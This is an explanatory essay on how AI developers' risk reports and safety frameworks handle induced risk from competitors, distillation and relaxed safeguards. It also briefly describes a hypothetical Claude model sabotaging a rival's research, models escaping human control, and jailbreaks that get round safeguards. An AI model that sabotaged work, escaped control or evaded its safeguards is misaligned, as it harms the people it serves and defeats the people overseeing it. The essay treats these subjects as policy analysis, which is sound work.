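# Why AI risk assessments avoid evaluating their own organization's influence

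## Direct risk and the risk that comes through other actors' responses

An artificial intelligence (AI) risk assessment is a document in which an organization judges how likely and how severe the harms from an AI system or actor are. AI companies write them to decide whether to release a model and with what protections. Governments write them to decide what to regulate, fund or restrict, and which foreign programs to worry about. Most of these documents concern what a model could do, or what a hostile person or state could do with it. They usually give much less space to how the organization's own releases, secrecy, spending and rules change the behavior of competitors and attackers, although those changes can make the world more or less dangerous. However, Anthropic, the US company that develops the Claude models, discusses this effect in its 2026 risk reports.

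### The documents and who writes them

A company's safety framework is its published policy on which AI capabilities trigger which precautions. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by the research group METR, counts twelve companies with such a policy, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft. Nine of these policies set capability thresholds, levels of ability at which a model could cause severe harm without added protections. For example, a model reaches OpenAI's "High" threshold for biology when it gives novices meaningfully more help in creating a known biological threat than the tools available in 2021 did. Eight of the twelve policies include conditions for halting development. California's SB 53 now requires large developers to publish such a framework.

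Two other documents apply the framework to particular models. A system card accompanies a model's release and describes its abilities, its behavior in tests and the precautions around it. In a periodic risk report, a company judges the overall risk of its models and explains its decisions to continue. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company publishes a risk report every three to six months, whether or not it has a new model to release. Its own specialists draft the report and their colleagues criticize it. The chief executive and the "Responsible Scaling Officer" then decide whether the assessment is adequate and what it means for development and deployment. The people who approve the report therefore also make the decisions whose effects outside the company it might examine.

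In its August 2026 report, for example, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models (models that pursue goals their developer did not intend) from "very low" to "low", and disclosed that it had no plan to release a stronger internal model called "Model 2", according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Outsiders sometimes check the reasoning, as METR did in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

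### Where the line falls

Direct risk is harm that comes through the assessor's own model or action, including misuse of that model. Induced risk is the increase or decrease in risk caused by other actors' responses to what the assessor does. Own influence is a broader term that covers every effect of an organization's choices on the behavior of competitors, attackers and governments. Induced risk is the consequence of that influence for safety. For example, a company whose rivals copy its prices influences them but may create little or no induced risk.

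Suppose a user finds a jailbreak, a way of wording requests that gets around a model's safeguards, and plans a cyberattack with the model's help. The user is another actor and might have done nothing if the model had not been released. The risk is still direct, because the harm would come from use of the assessor's own model.

Suppose a rival sees the release, cuts short its own safety tests and launches a month early. Any resulting harm would come from a model the assessor did not build and cannot repair, and it could happen even if the assessor's own model were perfectly safe. This induced risk depends on what the rival would have done without the release. If the rival would have launched on the same day anyway, the induced risk is zero, however dangerous its model may be. If the rival studies the release and copies one of its safeguards, the induced risk is negative.

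Stolen weights are a borderline case between direct and induced risk. The weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and a thief who has them can run the model where the developer can't monitor it and try to remove its safeguards. The theft is another actor's response to the model, which suggests induced risk, but the harm still comes from the assessor's own model. Anthropic's policy treats theft as part of the developer's own case, recommending that a developer argue that neither use of its products nor theft of its weights will make catastrophic harm significantly more likely. This is a sensible convention because the developer controls how the weights are secured. It covers the stolen copy, but if the thief uses what the weights reveal to build a new model, the risk from that new model is induced.

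### How a company changes what others do

Anthropic's first risk report, from February 2026, names several ways in which a developer of powerful models can speed up other developers. One is distillation, in which a rival sends the released model a great many questions and trains its own model to imitate the answers. This can pass on abilities without the safeguards, some of which are separate filters that scan requests and answers and that the rival has no reason to rebuild. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* argues that illicitly distilled models are unlikely to keep the original's protections, and that the danger multiplies if somebody releases the copy publicly. Anthropic has a commercial interest in stopping the practice, which its terms of service forbid, but the mechanism is plausible. By the rule above, the risk from a distilled model counts as induced because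 another developer built the model.

Rivals can also learn without copying any outputs. Trade secrets leak, and a competent team that studies a released model may infer how its makers improved it. Even just knowing that an approach works saves others the work of finding out.

A company can also influence its rivals through investment and the supply of hardware. When its product is profitable, investors become more willing to fund similar ones, including those of less careful firms. When it reserves large amounts of computing power, manufacturers have a reason to expand, which eventually makes more chips available to everyone, though rivals may have fewer in the short run. Neither effect requires rivals to see the model, so a company can have this influence even if it keeps the model secret, provided that investors and suppliers can see the spending.

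Release timing also affects risk, but it is hard to tell whether a delay raises or lowers risk overall. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) reports that Anthropic delayed the model in November 2026 to work on new protections. The company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the delay could grow if the work was not far enough along by January. The delay probably lowers direct risk, because the company has more time to find weaknesses before the public has access. The induced effect depends on competitors, who could respond to the reduced pressure by relaxing their own schedules or use the six weeks to try to take the lead. Anthropic warns in its own policy that if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong protections, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace.

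Companies most often hope to lower risk through safety norms. Anthropic (2026) writes in its history of the policy that its first framework was meant to offer an example others might draw on. In its February risk report, the company also argues that a frontier developer can make safety practices cheap enough for competitors to adopt. Safety frameworks did spread after Anthropic's appeared in September 2023, but it is unclear how much of the credit belongs to Anthropic. METR had introduced the concept earlier that year, and sixteen companies promised to publish frameworks at an international summit in Seoul in May 2024, so several of the twelve might have written one without Anthropic's example.

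### How a government changes what others do

A government has fewer models than an AI developer but more ways to affect other actors. Export controls on advanced chips slow a foreign developer by denying it computing power. They also give its government a reason to fund a domestic chip industry, and its engineers a reason to get more from the chips they have. Subsidies speed up work at home and may prompt matching subsidies abroad.

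Government purchasing affects risk by changing what suppliers do. An agency that requires security tests gives companies a reason to run them, which may also benefit other customers, while one that buys whatever arrives first rewards the company that skipped them.

Deregulation lowers costs for domestic firms, and other governments may then loosen their own rules so that their firms can keep up. Regulation can also spread between countries. When the European Union published a voluntary code for developers of general-purpose AI in July 2025, CSET, a policy research center at Georgetown University, suggested that the code's safety chapter might indicate which practices will shape expectations worldwide.

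Offensive use of AI, such as a state breaking into foreign networks, shows the target what the technology can do and gives it a reason to respond. The target may strengthen its defenses, build a similar capability, or do both.

Even when it is clear which way other actors will respond, the effect on safety may not be clear. Faster progress leaves less time for research and regulation, but Anthropic argues that it may also preserve the lead of democracies over authoritarian states. Readers who disagree about whether such a lead makes the world safer may also disagree about whether the acceleration helps or harms safety.

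### Adding the two parts together

The two components of risk fit into one sum:

change in total risk = direct change + the sum, over other actors, of (change in that actor's behavior × the risk per unit of that behavior)

In symbols, with *i* standing for each other actor in turn:

ΔR = ΔD + Σᵢ (Δbᵢ × rᵢ)

ΔD is the direct change. Δbᵢ is the difference between what actor *i* does and what it would have done if the assessor had chosen otherwise, and rᵢ is the risk per unit of that behavior. The behavior can be anything with a unit, such as months on the market, number of attacks, or share of requests that pass through a filter. If the behavior is protective, as filtering is, rᵢ is negative and more of the behavior lowers the total.

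Suppose a company's release directly adds 1 in 10,000 to the chance of some specified catastrophe. It also leads a rival to release its own model three months earlier, and that model adds 6 in 10,000 for each year it is in use. The three extra months add 1.5 in 10,000, which brings the total to 2.5 in 10,000. An assessment that assumes rivals won't react would include only the direct 1 in 10,000, even if it were entirely correct about the company's own model.

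The answer depends heavily on the three-month figure, which is the one the company is least able to observe. If the rival moved by only one month, the induced part would be 0.05, and if it moved by two months, the induced part would equal the direct part.

A rival's response can also reduce risk. Suppose the company publishes a safeguard along with its model. The rival still launches three months early, but it adopts the safeguard, which cuts its yearly risk from 0.60 to 0.40 per thousand. We can compare the rival's total risk up to one year after its original launch date. Without the company's release, the rival's model is out for twelve months at the old rate, for a risk of 0.60 per thousand. With the release, it is out for fifteen months at the new rate, for a risk of 0.50. The induced change is −0.10, which exactly cancels the direct risk of the release.

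This version of the example also shows a limit of the formula. Treated as separate terms, the earlier launch adds 0.15 and the safeguard removes 0.20 over the original twelve months, which gives −0.05. The correct figure is −0.10, because the lower rate also applies to the three extra months and removes another 0.05. When responses interact like this, the assessor has to compare the rival's whole risk in the two situations. The same is true when one response causes another, as when a second rival hurries because the first one did.

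Marginal risk is the risk that a system adds to a stated baseline, such as a world with competitors' models. It differs from induced risk because an assessor can measure it while taking those competitors' behavior as given.

### Accident, misuse and structure

This distinction partly overlaps with an older one. Writers on AI used to divide its dangers into accidents, in which a system behaves in ways nobody intended, and misuse, in which a person uses it unethically or maliciously. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, objected that both categories focus on the last step in the causal chain, the person who misused the technology or the system that failed. They proposed a third category, structural risk, for harm that arises because a technology changes the environment in which people make decisions and the incentives they face. Their example is the European railroad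 system before the First World War. The trains ran as designed, but their interlocking timetables required fast, all-or-nothing mobilization. This may have helped to cause the war and widen it, though historians still debate that reading.

A more recent example in the same article is the fatal crash of an Uber self-driving car in 2018. The car detected the victim early enough to brake, but engineers had switched off the emergency braking because they feared that an oversensitive system would make the car look bad next to competitors' vehicles. If we consider only the last step, the crash was an accident, and the risk was direct for Uber. For a competitor whose public progress added to the pressure, part of the risk was induced. The size of that part is hard to estimate because the engineers also wanted to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of cutting the unit.

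A single event can be classified as both an accident and an induced risk, because "accident" and "misuse" describe how the harm finally happens, while "direct" and "induced" describe how it relates to a particular organization's choices. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) makes a similar distinction using a newer list of misuse, misalignment and systemic risk. It places competitive races outside the list, as an amplifier that makes every item on it more likely and more severe.

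Structural risk is broader than induced risk because it includes pressures that no single organization created. Zwetsloot and Dafoe start by assuming that in many situations, a change in one agent's behavior would barely change the level of risk. If that holds for AI companies, Δbᵢ is close to zero for any one of them, and an assessment that ignores the company's influence loses very little. The assumption is most plausible in a crowded field, where someone else would soon have done the same thing. It is less plausible for the first company to demonstrate a new ability, or for a government that controls the supply of advanced chips.

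Their own military example suggests that the influence is large. Robert Work, a former US deputy secretary of defense, said that the United States would take the path of autonomous weapons only "if it turns out our adversaries do" and American forces found themselves too slow to compete. By his account, one state's deployment changes the other's decision. An adversary who reasoned as Work did would watch American deployments, so an American forecast of that adversary's weapons program would need to account for them.

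## What company risk assessments say about their effect on others

A company can leave induced risk out of its documents, mention it in passing, analyze how the effect works and in which direction, or let it change a verdict or a decision. Anthropic's two 2026 risk reports are the hardest test for the claim that companies leave the subject out, because each has a section about it.

### The February 2026 report

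Anthropic's February 2026 *Risk Report* is 104 pages long and covers the company's activities as a whole, including models that only its own staff use. Most of it concerns four threats. Anthropic rated the risk from automated research and development "very low". It rated the risks of sabotage by its models and of help with known kinds of chemical and biological weapons "very low but not negligible". It rated the risk of help with novel chemical and biological weapons "low", with substantial uncertainty.

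Other AI developers appear in the sabotage chapter as possible victims. In one of its eight scenarios, a Claude model corrupts research inside another well-funded developer, and in a second, it distorts decisions within a major government. The risk to competitors is direct because it comes through Anthropic's own model, and it is separate from how they respond to Anthropic.

Anthropic discusses other developers' responses for about a page, under the heading "Acceleration dynamics" on page 86. It writes that, apart from the risks its systems pose directly, it may add to global risk by helping other developers build powerful models sooner. It lists the channels described earlier, from distillation and leaks to investment and chip supply. It concedes that even if its protections keep direct risk low, it may be speeding up developers whose models pose similar risks and have weaker safeguards.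 In the notation used earlier, ΔD could be close to zero while the sum over other actors is large.

Anthropic says it isn't obvious whether acceleration raises or lowers risk overall, and gives three considerations on each side in a footnote. Acceleration may raise risk by leaving less time to study models that are capable enough to be informative but not yet dangerous, to practice with safeguards, and to adapt and regulate. It may lower risk by preserving the lead of democracies, and by making it more likely that developers build advanced AI with something like today's training methods, which Anthropic considers less likely than some alternatives to produce dangerous goals. Advanced AI may also arrive before hardware is as plentiful as it could be, which would limit how quickly the AI could improve and how much power it could concentrate.

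These arguments don't account for who speeds up or how, though the effect of acceleration depends on both. Shortly before, in its post on distillation, Anthropic had accused three Chinese laboratories, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of generating over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. If that copying worked, it shortened the lead that Anthropic hopes, in the footnote, to preserve. Anthropic also writes that reserving computing power increases its supply, which brings plentiful hardware closer. So two of the three reassuring arguments fail for at least one of the channels that Anthropic names on the same page. The third, about training methods, is stronger, but it depends on a forecast that later methods would be worse.

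Anthropic closes the section by calling these effects "inherently difficult to quantify or analyze" and "meaningful caveats" to the low-risk findings in the rest of the document. It doesn't estimate how much time any rival has gained. The section links to the distillation post, which includes a count of exchanges. That count doesn't measure the months gained, but it would have been a starting point for an estimate.

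### How Anthropic weighs the benefits

The next section describes in about four pages the good Anthropic can do by staying at the frontier of AI development. Some of these benefits don't depend on how any competitor responds. For example, nonprofits get discounts of 70 to 75 percent, and more than 10,000 scientists had used Anthropic's connectors to scientific literature in the previous 28 days.

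Much of the rest concerns Anthropic's own influence, above all its hope that competitors will adopt safety practices it has made affordable and that policymakers will find them practical enough to write into law. Its examples include Constitutional AI, which trains a model against a written set of principles, and Clio, which studies how people use AI without exposing their conversations. Anthropic says that the training method is now widely used and that Clio has inspired similar work elsewhere. The company also lists its advice to governments on export controls and its support for California's SB 53.

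Anthropic discusses induced risk in two places. It mentions the harmful part as a caveat in the section on acceleration. In the next section, it presents the spread of safeguards to rivals, which is negative induced risk, as a benefit.

Anthropic also applies different standards of evidence to the benefits and harms of its influence. It supports the benefits with named tools, programs and laws, but when it discusses acceleration, it names no rival and cites no case. Both claims depend on what other developers would have done without Anthropic, which is hard to know, but the company treats this difficulty as a reason for caution only when it discusses the harm.

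Anthropic gives its overall verdict in two sentences. It first writes that risks are low for each of its priority threats, although acceleration is a "difficult-to-analyze caveat" that it will continue to assess. It then concludes that its AI development and deployment so far pass a societal cost-benefit test, because they keep the company in a position to carry out potentially beneficial activities.

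A hypothetical example shows why this step needs a plausible range for induced harm. Suppose the benefits are worth 10 units and the expected harm from direct risks is 2. The company passes the test if the induced harm is below 8. If the plausible range is −5 to 5, the company passes wherever the true figure falls in that range, and it can reasonably leave the matter as a caveat. If the range is −5 to 20, the company may fail. A reader told only that the effect is hard to analyze can't know which range applies. If the 10 units already include safety practices that rivals have copied, the range must exclude those practices to avoid double counting.

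Anthropic says it keeps its discussion of benefits short because it regards current risks from its systems as low, and that the section may become "more load-bearing" if they rise. It also says it does not want to stay at the frontier regardless of the consequences. Tying the discussion of benefits to the level of risk is sensible for direct risk, since a small risk needs only a small benefit to justify it. It works less well for acceleration, which Anthropic concedes could do harm even while its own models are safe.

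The caveat is also easy to miss. In the executive summary, Anthropic repeats that risks are low and that its activities pass the cost-benefit test but does not mention acceleration, so anyone who reads only the summary will learn nothing about the company's effect on other developers.

### What the August 2026 report added

Anthropic's 186-page second *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, rates four threats. Two of the ratings got worse, though neither rose above "low", according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary for security specialists. One of the two, the rating for known chemical and biological weapons, changed after Anthropic disclosed that a filter had been missing for eleven months. Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer who follows the AI companies closely, reports in his commentary *Anthropic Risk Report* that the lapse involved about 50,000 people and 133 million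 exchanges, all from contractors who supply human feedback for training. Acceleration is not one of the four rated threats, so it has no rating that Anthropic could revise in this way when new evidence appears.

The August discussion of acceleration is broader than the February one. In Mowshowitz's summary, other developers distill Anthropic's models, pick up its internal research as it spreads, and attract investment because Anthropic has shown what is possible and profitable. They also use Claude for their own AI development. This channel is missing from the February list and could become important. A rival that has Claude write its training code or run its experiments gains speed without training on Claude's answers, so defenses built to catch distillation might not detect it.

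Mowshowitz adds another channel of influence, arguing that developers push harder when they are behind and that Anthropic's lead is clearly having this effect on OpenAI. This is his own judgment, and he doesn't measure the effect. Companies have the most trouble observing this kind of influence because the evidence is in a competitor's internal discussions.

Distillation now has its own subsection. Anthropic defines a "distillation attack" as the unauthorized and systematic extraction of a model's outputs to train a separate model, by someone who gets around controls such as regional restrictions and breaks the company's usage policy. This definition suits a security team deciding which accounts to close, but it fits induced risk less well. The danger from a copied model depends on what it can do and how well its developer protects it, not on whether the developer had permission to collect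 the outputs.

Distillation is also the one channel for which Anthropic has published figures. In October, Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reported early evidence that new methods had cut the data that distillers harvest by around 90 to 99 percent. The company wrote that distillation had been used extensively to help overseas laboratories keep pace with American ones, and that the resulting models had in practice been released without proportionate safeguards. As an example, it said that the Chinese developer Zhipu had distilled the cyber capabilities of leading American models.

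A 90 percent cut in the 16 million exchanges that Anthropic reported in February would leave 1.6 million, while a 99 percent cut would leave 160,000. The Hacker News (2026) reports that Google's threat intelligence group disrupted attempts to extract the reasoning abilities of its Gemini models that involved more than 100,000 prompts. Even a 99 percent cut would therefore leave room for an operation of the size that Google disrupted. The percentage also measures data, but safety depends on how much sooner a rival has a dangerous ability, and with what protections. If a distiller gets most of what it needs from the first tenth of the data, a 90 percent cut accomplishes little.

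Defenses against distillation can also make a model harder to oversee. The Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), an issue brief from an industry body, explains that a model's written reasoning is a prime target for copying because it reflects how the model reaches its answers. This gives developers a motive to hide that reasoning from users. Mowshowitz points out that people outside the company then see only an impoverished version of what the model is thinking. A step that lowers induced risk may therefore raise direct risk a little, since outsiders have less chance of noticing when a model misbehaves. An assessment that covers the two kinds of risk in separate chapters could easily miss this tradeoff.

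A smaller incident shows how much it matters which chapter of a risk assessment covers an event. A few contractors obtained a key to Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable models, and could hold unrestricted conversations with it. Anthropic discussed this under biological weapons, reviewed the logs and judged the risk low. Mowshowitz agrees that biological misuse was unlikely, but his biggest worry "by far" would be that somebody used the access for distillation.

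In August, Anthropic gave new examples of the benefits of staying at the frontier. Mowshowitz's list of them includes the long delay before general release of Mythos-class models, during which selected organizations used Mythos Preview under a program called Project Glasswing. It also includes the company's refusal to cross certain lines on surveillance and autonomous weapons, its support for state safety laws, and its opposition to a federal override of those laws. Most of these are attempts to change what governments and other companies do. Anthropic again concluded that the benefits of its continued development outweigh the downsides. Mowshowitz praises the company for disclosing so much and sees some merit in several of its claims, but writes that it obviously can't be objective about the result.

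Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report*, the first in an annual series, measures progress toward five goals, including making AI safety "a universal practice backstopped by law". No company can reach that goal alone, so by adopting it, Anthropic accepts that it can track its effect on other organizations at least roughly. This makes it harder to argue that its harmful effects on them can't be assessed.

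### Where the effect on rivals already changes decisions

Induced risk did not change Anthropic's overall verdict in either report, but concern about helping rivals has changed what the company publishes. When the research group METR studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, the company had the right to remove confidential material from the published findings. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic described the cuts as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers."

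A company has commercial reasons to keep such information from its rivals, so the cuts don't prove that Anthropic was thinking about induced risk. They do show that it can judge, item by item, whether a piece of information would speed up a competitor. This is an easier version of the judgment that Anthropic in February called difficult to analyze, because a cautious editor can cut anything that might help a rival without estimating how much it would help.

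Anthropic's decision about Model 2, its strongest internal model, is more ambiguous. Axios reports that the company does not plan to release the model but is not slowing development broadly. If Anthropic held it back because a release would push rivals to go faster, induced risk would have changed a major decision. Mowshowitz mentions this as one plausible reason, but also suggests that the model may be too dangerous to release, or so specialized for internal work that there is little point in releasing it. The decision fits all three explanations, so it is weak evidence for any one of them.

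Outside reviewers have concentrated on direct risk. METR reviewed the August chapter on automated research and development. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) covers the chapter on misalignment. Neither review is about the section on acceleration.

### Other companies' frameworks

The Frontier Model Forum, whose members include Anthropic and its competitors OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Meta, also warns that copying a model can spread its abilities without its safeguards. It adds that how much the copy can do depends partly on how many outputs the copier obtains and how much computing power it has for training. But companies tend to discuss copying as a security problem. The Hacker News reports that Google's group said distillation attacks do not typically pose a risk to average users. This is correct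 for people who use Gemini, but it leaves out people who might be harmed by someone using the copied model.

The safety frameworks themselves contain less on this subject. In the April 2025 version of its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI reserves the right to relax its safeguards if another developer releases a comparably dangerous system without such safeguards. One condition is that OpenAI's protections must remain stronger than the other developer's, "to avoid a race to the bottom on safety". Here OpenAI is considering its own influence, since it assumes that other developers would follow if it weakened its protections to match a careless rival's. It doesn't say how likely this is or how far they would go. But the concern limits what OpenAI may do, while Anthropic's much longer discussion of acceleration includes no comparable rule.

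In the February 2025 revision of its *Frontier Safety Framework*, Google DeepMind presents its precautions as recommendations for the whole industry. It writes that they would protect society effectively only if all relevant organizations provided similar protection, and that its own adoption may depend on whether others adopt them too. Here other developers' choices affect Google DeepMind, but the reverse effect follows easily. If every developer made its precautions conditional like this, each one's hesitation would give the others a reason to hesitate.

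Meta presented its effect on others as an advantage. When it announced its *Frontier AI Framework* in February 2025, it argued that releasing models openly, so that anyone can download and modify them, encourages competition and innovation and strengthens American technological leadership. These are claims about how other companies and countries will respond. If openness influences others as much as Meta argues, the induced risk could also be large, because any developer, careful or not, can build on Meta's work.

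xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, organized the risk framework it published in August 2025 around malicious use and loss of control. Neither category covers how rivals respond to xAI's model releases.

None of the twelve companies with published policies in METR's 2025 count is Chinese. The nearest Chinese counterpart is a framework that Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute, and Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy, published in July 2025. It lists systemic risks alongside misuse, accidents and loss of control. This category could include competitive pressure, but it describes AI's effects on society in general, not the effects of one laboratory's decisions. The lack of Chinese policies also affects Anthropic's own assessment. To estimate the induced risk from distillation, Anthropic would need to know what precautions DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax take, and none of them appears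 in METR's count.

| Document | Effects on others that it covers | Treatment |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic, risk report, February 2026 | Distillation, leaks, investment, chip supply; spread of safety practices | Analyzed; a caveat to the verdict, missing from the summary |
| Anthropic, risk report, August 2026 | The same, plus rivals' use of Claude for AI development; more on distillation | Analyzed; the company still passes its own cost-benefit test |
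| OpenAI, framework, April 2025 | A race to the bottom if OpenAI matched a careless rival | Mentioned; limits one decision |
| Google DeepMind, framework, February 2025 | Value of its precautions if others adopt them | Mentioned, mostly as others' effect on the company |
| Meta, framework and announcement, February 2025 | Competition and American leadership through open release | Mentioned as a benefit |
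| xAI, framework, August 2025 | None in its two risk categories | Absent |
| Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, framework, July 2025 | Systemic risks in general | Mentioned at most |

The comparison is a little unfair to Anthropic's competitors. A framework contains rules for future decisions, while a risk report applies such rules to actual models, which gives a company more reason to discuss consequences. Companies also revise their frameworks often, and the ones in the table date from 2025. Anthropic's reports became longer and more detailed within six months.

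A broader review suggests that the frameworks have more basic weaknesses. *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray, Campos and colleagues, 2025) graded twelve companies on 65 criteria taken from risk management in safety-critical industries. The criteria cover how a company identifies, analyzes and treats risks, and how it governs the whole process. Scores ranged from 8 to 35 percent. A company that combined the best practices of all twelve would have scored only 52 percent. Almost all the companies failed to state in numbers how much risk they would tolerate, to say which capabilities would make them pause development, and to search systematically for unidentified risks.

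These findings are a reason not to read too much into the silence on induced risk. It is not surprising that a company with no numerical limit for the risk from its own models has no estimate for the risk from someone else's. But the missing limit also makes the omission matter more. If a company had said it would accept, for instance, a 1 in 10,000 chance of catastrophe per year, critics could ask whether induced risk alone might exceed that. Without a limit, there is nothing to compare an estimate with, and the company can add any caveat, however serious, without having to change its decision.

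However, a company could correct all three of these common failures and still never ask how it affects its competitors. This may be partly because the criteria are borrowed from older industries, where that question usually matters less. The operator of a chemical plant, for example, can usually assess its safety without considering whether the plant will lead a rival to rush to build another, but an AI developer can't set that question aside as easily.

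### How far the claim of omission holds

Some AI companies discuss their effect on others in their risk assessments. Anthropic has done so twice, in a dedicated section, and admitted that the effect could undermine its low-risk findings. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta make remarks too short to count as analysis, though OpenAI's has practical consequences. xAI's 2025 framework does not discuss the subject.

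No company in the table rates induced risk as it rates direct risk, puts a range on it, or says how large it would have to be before the company slowed down. This includes Anthropic, whose February discussion of acceleration could have been much more alarming without requiring any change to the verdict that followed. Anthropic does cite the helpful side of its influence as a reason for continuing. Distillation is a partial exception, because Anthropic measures it and spends money to reduce it. But it is also the form of induced risk where someone else is breaking the rules and preventing the harm protects the company's business. Anthropic has no comparable figures for the effects of its ordinary releases and spending.

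## Measuring a model's risk against competitors' models

Many safety frameworks mention competitors, mostly as a standard of comparison. A company may judge a new model by how much risk it adds to a world that already contains other companies' models, and some policies allow weaker precautions when the added risk is small. Companies that make this comparison usually treat their competitors' models as given, even though their own releases may have influenced those models.

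### Choosing a baseline

Absolute risk is the total risk a system poses, and marginal risk is the risk it adds to a stated baseline. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (2025), a Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) policy brief by Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, explains that marginal risk is usually easier to measure. Catastrophes are rare and depend on circumstances, so a developer has little evidence about the absolute chance of one. It can more easily test whether people do better at a dangerous task with a model than without it.

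The result depends on the baseline. Suppose a team of amateurs would have a 7 percent chance of carrying out a certain attack with a company's new model. The company could compare that figure with any of these:

| Baseline | Team's chance of success | Marginal risk of the new model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No AI | 1% | 6 points |
| The tools of a past year | 2% | 5 points |
| The company's own previous model | 4% | 3 points |
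| A competitor's current model | 6% | 1 point |

All four results are correct, and a company that reports only the last can truthfully call the added risk small.

But suppose the competitor built its model by distilling the company's previous one, and that its model would otherwise have given the team only a 3 percent chance. The company's two releases together then raised the team's chance by 4 points, to 7 percent. The comparison with the competitor shows an increase of 1 point because the company's earlier influence is already in the baseline. It also leaves out future influence. If the new release helps the competitor reach 9 percent next year, the test for the company's following model will be even more lenient. In the notation used earlier, the company has set every Δbᵢ to zero.

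The first two baselines don't have this problem, since nothing a company does now can change what people could do in 2021. But they don't measure induced risk either, because a fixed baseline shows how much risk has risen without showing who caused the rise.

Companies often use a fixed baseline to decide whether a model is dangerous. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which covers its legal duties in California and the European Union, uses the 2021 baseline mentioned earlier for known biological and chemical threats. For novel biological and chemical weapons, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) suggests comparing against a world with only the best AI models of 2023. Competitors' current models matter more when a company then decides how much protection a dangerous model needs, so the precautions attached to a threshold can weaken even if the threshold stays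 the same.

Other industries also use marginal risk, but seldom in this way. European transport regulation includes a principle that a new system must be no more dangerous than the state of the art, which keeps standards from falling. Williams and colleagues find it hard to imagine an aviation company persuading a regulator to let it relax its safety measures because a competitor had caused more deaths. The closest parallel they offer is biosecurity, where one more laboratory working with a widely studied virus may add little risk, but those laboratories are strictly regulated.

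### The policies in October 2025

Thirteen organizations had published safety frameworks when GovAI's brief appeared in October 2025. Williams and colleagues found that at least six of them (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon) referred, explicitly or implicitly, to risk relative to competitors' models.

Anthropic's clause had grown broader. Its 2023 policy allowed looser restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer heading for a global catastrophe, and only after consulting governments. From October 2024, Anthropic could lower its required safeguards if another developer passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's capability thresholds without equivalent protections and in a way that seriously endangered the world. It reasoned that its own contribution to the risk would then be small. If it did lower them, it promised to acknowledge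 the overall level of risk and to press the US government for regulation.

In September 2025, Google DeepMind removed the statement that its adoption of precautions might depend on whether others adopted them. It could still choose weaker security for a model no more capable than publicly available models with weaker security. Microsoft measured what a model added to available tools, including open-weights models, which anyone can download. Amazon compared its models with public research and existing tools, which might include other companies' models.

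Meta's test was the most permissive in principle. A model met its "critical" threshold only if a specified threat scenario would not occur without that model. Suppose two companies each release a model that could guide the same attack. If either model were removed, the attack would still be possible with the other, so neither meets the test, even if the attack was impossible before both releases. The wording permits this result, though a sensible reviewer might avoid it, and it is unclear how Meta applied the definition.

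These rules can also create induced risk. Williams and colleagues point out that Meta weighs benefits as well as risks when it releases models below its critical threshold, which may lead it to accept weaker protections. Companies that compare themselves with Meta could then weaken their own. An assessor normally has to guess how competitors will react to a release, but in this case some competitors have said in writing that they may relax their safeguards in response.

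### Three things a company would have to show

Of the six, only Anthropic and OpenAI explained their reasoning. Both argued that when a similarly capable model is available without comparable protections, strict safeguards on their own model may do little to make the world safer. The argument is reasonable up to a point. Safeguards cost money, take time and sometimes block legitimate users, and a company has little reason to accept these drawbacks if attackers can use the other model instead. Williams and colleagues argue that a company must complete three steps to rely on this reasoning.

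Before a company weakens its protections because of a competitor's model, it must establish that the model has crossed the relevant capability threshold. If it overestimates the model, it will weaken those protections for no reason. Companies struggle to assess even their own models. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it applied stricter protections while it was still determining whether the model needed them. A company may have only public claims about a competitor's model, and these can be incomplete, exaggerated, or based on tests that aren't comparable. Collaborating on evaluations helps, and companies have sometimes done so, but a careless competitor seems the least likely to take part.

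The company must then show that the competitor's protections are weaker. It risks underestimating them because developers keep some safeguards secret for security or commercial reasons, and others don't show in a model's behavior. Two companies can also get equivalent protection from different techniques. Williams and colleagues add that companies seem to lack rigorous ways to evaluate their own safeguards, so they are unlikely to judge someone else's reliably.

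Finally, the company must determine that weakening its protections would not meaningfully raise total risk. For deliberate misuse, this depends on whether attackers know about the competitor's model, can switch to it easily, and gain nothing from using both. But a terrorist may know only the more famous model, or lack the hardware to run an open model. Two models with different strengths may be more useful together than either alone.

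The argument is weaker still for accidents, because the harm depends on how many people are exposed. If unsafe health advice from a poorly protected model seriously harms one user in a million, a competitor with 10 million users causes 10 such cases. If a company with 50 million users drops to the same standard, the total rises to 60. If one badly controlled model has a 1 percent chance of escaping human control, two such models together carry a risk of nearly 2 percent, even if they don't interact.

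Better information would help with the first two steps but not fix these problems with the third. The argument is strongest when a well-informed attacker can already download an equally capable model for free. A clause that covers every kind of risk goes well beyond that case.

Measuring risk against competitors' models also raises a legal difficulty. The brief gives the example of a worker exposed to asbestos in five mines, where exposure in any two would have been enough to cause the disease. Each mining company could say that its own precautions would have made no difference, but some courts would still hold all of them liable. An AI company might face similar liability if it recognized a danger, protected against it, and then withdrew the protection because a competitor had none.

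### How standards can fall

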